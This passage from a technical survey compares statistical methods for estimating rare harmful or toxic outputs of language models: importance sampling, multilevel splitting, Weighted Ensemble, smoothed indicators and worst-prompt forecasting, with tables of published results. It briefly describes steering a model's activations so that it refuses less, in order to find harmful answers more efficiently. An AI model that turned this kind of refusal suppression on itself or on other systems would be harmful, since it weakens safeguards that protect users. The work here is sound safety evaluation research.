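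The program has to make this choice once per run. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead mixes the two models' probabilities at every token. The proposal can then produce everything the model can, but the limit on the weight of a T-token answer is only α^(−T), which is about 38,000 for 100 tokens even if the model contributes 90% of each token's probability. The method also switches to the original model after a chosen number of tokens, so the rest of the answer doesn't affect the weight.

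A weight limit W also gives a confidence bound, because the model's failure rate p is at most W times the proposal's failure rate, which the evaluator can bound by counting failures. If 25,000 proposal draws contain no failure, p is at most W × 1.2 in 10,000 with 95% confidence. This bound improves on plain sampling only if W is below 1, which requires every possible failure to be more common under the proposal than under the model. The mixture can't guarantee that, because its weight limit, 1/α, is at least 1.

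Median-of-means is useful when the evaluator has proved that the variance is small but can't rule out a few very large weights. Suppose the standard deviation of a draw is known to be at most 0.001, weights up to 5 are possible, and the evaluator takes 100,000 draws. The table compares different theorems' error bounds, expressed per 10,000.

| Estimator and theorem | 95% confidence | Risk of 1 in a million |
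|---|---|---|
| Average, Chebyshev | 0.14 | 32 |
| Average, Bennett | 0.70 | 2.6 |
| Median-of-means | 0.31 | 0.66 |

As before, the median has an advantage only at very high confidence.

### Expected loss

Severity can produce heavy tails even without importance sampling. The expected loss is the average over runs of L(y), the loss from a run, which is zero when nothing goes wrong. In the earlier example, where one failure in a thousand costs $1 billion and the others cost $1,000, the expected loss is about $100 per run and the standard deviation of L(y) is about $316,000.

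With 25,000 ordinary runs, the average loss is about 10 cents in nearly all evaluations, but over $40,000 in the one in 400 that includes a billion-dollar failure. The median of the 25 block means is zero in practice, and it can't recover a loss that hardly any sample contains. The theorem's radius is $20,000.

Importance sampling can help if the proposal favors the costly failures. The best proposal for estimating expected loss draws each run y with probability proportional to P(y)L(y), so 99.9% of its draws would be billion-dollar failures. A proposal that is perfect for estimating the failure rate produces a billion-dollar failure only once in 1,000 draws. With 25,000 draws, it gives the failure rate exactly, but its estimate of expected loss has a standard error of 20%.

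Taking a median with this second proposal is risky. A block of 1,000 draws contains one billion-dollar failure on average, and the median of 25 blocks is most likely about $100, the correct value. With 50 blocks of 500 draws instead, the median is most likely 10 cents.

A confidence bound on the expected loss requires an upper limit on the loss from one run, by Bahadur and Savage's argument. If the limit is $1 billion and 25,000 ordinary runs produce no failure, we can conclude with 95% confidence that the expected loss is at most about $120,000 per run.

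Many evaluations avoid heavy tails by grading severity on a short scale. Angell and colleagues used an automated judge that scores answers from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.25, and counted answers scoring at least 0.75 as harmful. An average of such scores can't have a heavy tail, but the scale can't record that one failure is a million times as severe as another.

### Estimating one rare token

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) introduced a test problem that later papers have reused. The task is to estimate how often a random input makes a model choose a particular next token. The model always picks the token with the highest score, or logit, so only the input is random.

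"Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models" tests estimation methods on models with one, two and four layers, using eight kinds of input, such as random English words and fragments of Python code. The target tokens had probabilities between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Each method could call the model 65,536 times, too few for plain sampling to find most of these tokens even once.

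Two of the methods use importance sampling over inputs. One calculates which input tokens raise the target's logit and samples them more often, treating each position separately. The other takes a random walk through whole inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find combinations of tokens that work only together. The separate-position method did better on the smaller models and the random walk on the larger ones.

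They also tried activation extrapolation, which can work without any input that produces the target. It runs the model on n ordinary inputs and splits each final activation, the list of numbers from which the model computes its logits, into two uncorrelated parts. It combines every first part with every second part and counts how many of the n² artificial activations would produce the target. The resulting estimate is accurate if the two parts are independent, but uncorrelated parts can still be dependent.

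Importance sampling had lower errors overall than activation extrapolation, which came next. Fitting a bell curve to the gap between logits was barely better than guessing the same constant for every token. The smallest reference probabilities were uncertain because they came from 4.3 billion samples. A token with a probability of 1 in a billion appeared only about four times, giving a relative standard error of nearly 50%.

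Parulekar and Liu revisited this problem in July 2026 and found that importance sampling often found no suitable input for the rarest tokens, so it returned exactly zero. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, most of all for the rarest tokens.

They propose multilevel splitting, which breaks one very small probability into a product of larger ones. The program starts with many activations and measures how far the target's logit is below the highest logit for each. It discards the activations with the largest gaps, copies the rest, and moves the copies at random without letting them fall back below the current level. Then it raises the level and repeats. If a tenth of the activations survive each round, nine rounds reach a probability of 1 in a billion.

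Ideal multilevel splitting is unbiased. In this version, though, the random moves follow a distribution fitted to the activations, and any mismatch with the real distribution can bias the estimate. Parulekar and Liu traced some severe underestimates to such a mismatch.

Which method performed better depended on the loss used to score errors. Wu and Hilton had used a loss that is infinite for an estimate of zero, so they first adjusted all the estimates using the known answers. Under this loss, an estimate ten times too low is penalized almost five times as much as one ten times too high. Parulekar and Liu designed a loss that stays finite at zero and lets the user choose how much more to penalize underestimates. With roughly equal penalties, splitting beat activation extrapolation on the one-layer and four-layer models and tied on the two-layer model. With much heavier penalties for underestimates,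 activation extrapolation did better because its errors were mostly upwards. Such a loss can help a safety evaluator choose a method, but only on problems where the answer is already known.

### Estimating rare answers to a fixed prompt

A model that samples its tokens at random can give both safe and harmful answers to the same prompt. Angell and colleagues sampled 10,000 answers to each of 313 harmful requests. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 1.6% of the requests when it always chose the most likely token, but it gave at least one harmful answer to 74% of them when sampled 10,000 times per request.

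To estimate these rates with fewer samples, they created a proposal distribution by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes it less likely to refuse. The estimates generally matched those from plain sampling while using 10 to 20 times fewer samples. The comparison left out requests for which 10,000 plain samples had found no harmful answer, so it provides little evidence about accuracy on the rarest failures. For one request, importance sampling put the rate for the model Phi-4 at 5 in a trillion, while a reworded version of the request had a rate of 1.5 in 1,000. The first figure is too small to check by plain sampling, and the estimate would also be very low if importance sampling had missed a failure mode.

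Yang and colleagues change the model's weights instead of its activations. Training rewards the proposal for moving towards the failure and penalizes it for departing too far from the original model. They tested this on GPT-2 Small, which has about 120 million parameters, and a 2.6-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2, using more than 300 events with probabilities as low as 1 in a billion. For events where the model produces a particular token, with probabilities below 1 in 10 million, the method was on average over 800 times as efficient as plain sampling, even with training included. With 128 samples per estimate on GPT-2, 95% of estimates were within a factor of about 16 of the true value, averaged over these events. This is impressive for so few samples, but an evaluator can calculate the factor only if they already know the true probability.

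Liu and colleagues use a method called Weighted Ensemble, which draws every token from the original model rather than a proposal but changes how many continuations it explores. At several points during generation, the program groups partial answers by how likely they seem to end in failure. It copies answers in small groups that seem likely to fail and drops some from large groups, then divides each group's total weight equally among its members. If one answer with a weight of 1/1,000 becomes ten copies, each copy has a weight of 1/10,000. The final estimate is the total weight of the answers that fail, and it is unbiased however the program forms the groups.

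They compared methods on a small story-writing model with 33 million parameters. For one prompt, the reference rate of toxic stories was 1.24 in 100,000, and each estimate used 14,336 samples. The table gives their results over 40 repetitions, plus a row we calculated for plain Monte Carlo. All rates are per 100,000.

| Method | Average estimate | Standard deviation of one estimate | Estimates equal to zero |
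|---|---|---|---|
| Plain Monte Carlo (calculated) | 1.24 | 2.9 | 84% |
| Twisted sequential Monte Carlo, an earlier method with a learned proposal | 1.37 | 4.3 | 12.5% |
| Angell and colleagues' method | 1.67 | 3.7 | 10.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouping by toxicity score | 1.86 | 4.8 | 5.9% |
| Weighted Ensemble, grouping first by the model's internal activations | 1.29 | 2.0 | 2.9% |

Only the last method had a smaller standard deviation than plain sampling, and it was still 1.6 times the rate. The proposal-based methods gave estimates of zero far less often than plain sampling would, but occasional large overestimates made them less precise overall. The reference rate is also uncertain, since it comes from about 13 toxic stories in a million samples.

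### Forecasting from the worst prompts

Jones and colleagues estimate how likely the worst of many future prompts is to produce a given behaviour. They measure this probability for each test prompt, take the ten highest values, and transform each value q into −ln(−ln q). If the tail has the shape they assume, the transformed values rise in a straight line with the logarithm of the number of prompts, and extending the line gives a forecast for a much larger set.

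In tests on requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, the forecasts used 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000. They were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time. They were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the transformed values. The forecasts rely on the extreme values that a median would discard, so they are sensitive to which prompts are in the test set.

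None of these methods gives a confidence interval with guaranteed coverage for a fixed number of samples.

| Method | Smallest probability tested | Unbiased? | Interval for the true value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton, importance sampling | 1 in a billion | In principle, before the final adjustment | None |
| Wu and Hilton, activation extrapolation | 1 in a billion | No | None |
| Parulekar and Liu | 1 in a billion | Only if the fitted distribution is correct | None |
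| Angell and colleagues | About 1 in 10,000, checked by plain sampling | Yes | None |
| Yang and colleagues | 1 in a billion | Yes | None |
| Liu and colleagues | About 1 in 100,000 | Yes | Approximate, with many samples |
| Jones and colleagues | Forecasts the highest probability among up to 90,000 prompts | No | None |

Liu and colleagues proved that their estimate approaches a Gaussian distribution as the number of samples grows. In the story experiment, however, the standard deviation was larger than the rate and the estimates couldn't be negative, so their distribution was far from Gaussian.

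### Replacing the indicator with a probability

Counting failures uses almost none of the token probabilities that a language model calculates during a run. Suppose a run fails if it contains a forbidden token. The evaluator can add up the token's probability at each step until it first appears, and record this sum instead of 0 or 1. The expected value of the sum equals the failure rate. If the token has a probability of 1 in a million at each of 100 steps, almost every run gives a value of 1 in 10,000, even though hardly any run contains the token.

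Yang and colleagues used this method to calculate their reference probabilities. For the rarest single-token events, the relative standard errors were only about 1%.

Smoothing helps less when failures depend on a rare opening. Suppose one opening in 1,000 leads to the forbidden token with probability 0.1 at the next step, and the token is impossible otherwise. The smoothed value is 0.1 in one run out of 1,000 and zero in the rest. This reduces the variance tenfold, and the median of 25 block means, each from 1,000 runs, is most likely the correct 1 in 10,000 instead of zero. But an upper confidence bound still has to allow for dangerous openings that no run reached. The exact binomial bound no longer applies, because the values aren't just 0 and 1. If the token is likely at many steps but happens not to appear, the sum of its probabilities over the run can exceed 1.

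Re and colleagues developed a more general version. They give every partial answer a number, called a potential, and write the final result as the sum of the changes in potential from one token to the next. They replace each change with its average over all possible next tokens. The estimate is unbiased for any potential fixed in advance. Using the probability that the partial answer will end in failure as the potential would reduce the variance to zero, but calculating that probability is as hard as the original problem.

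The benefit depends on how well the evaluator can approximate that probability. For half of the specific phrases that could be assessed, estimating their frequency in GPT-2's output took only about 1.2% of the computation that plain sampling would need for the same precision. For estimates of how often stories fell into particular ranges of a readability score, potentials learned from data reduced the variance by only about 12%. A judge's verdict on a long answer is probably more like the readability score than a specific phrase.

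Smoothing over the next token resembles the preintegration that Case used for financial options, but the smoothed value still jumps whenever an earlier token changes, so the theorems that prove fast convergence for RQMC don't apply.

### Importance sampling with evenly spread points

Importance sampling can also prepare a function for RQMC. Many simulations use Gaussian inputs, which can take any value, while RQMC points lie in a unit cube. Mapping the Gaussian inputs to the cube sends the most extreme ones to its edges, where the function may grow without limit.

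Pan, Ouyang and He (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification Using Importance-Sampled Quasi-Monte Carlo with Dimension-Independent Convergence Rates*, sample extreme inputs more often than the original distribution would and give them smaller weights, which fall to zero at the edges quickly enough to cancel the growth of the function. The weighted estimate can then have finite variance even when the plain Monte Carlo estimate has infinite variance.

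The weights also have a known upper bound. The user chooses a number θ, at most 1/2, for each input, and that input multiplies the weight by at most 1/(1 − θ). If θ = 0.01 for each of 100 inputs, no weight exceeds about 2.7.

The method has been applied to equations for diffusion through a material with random properties. These equations can have hundreds or thousands of inputs. The root mean squared error of a scrambled net shrinks almost as fast as n^(−1/2 − a), where a is between 0 and 1/2 and depends on how smooth the problem is and how quickly the later inputs lose importance. The rate does not depend on the number of inputs, and the estimate is an ordinary average without a median.

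The theorem requires first derivatives in every combination of inputs. A failure indicator doesn't have them, but a loss that changes gradually with the inputs may have them. For a language model, smaller weights at the edges of the cube would not remove the jumps inside it.
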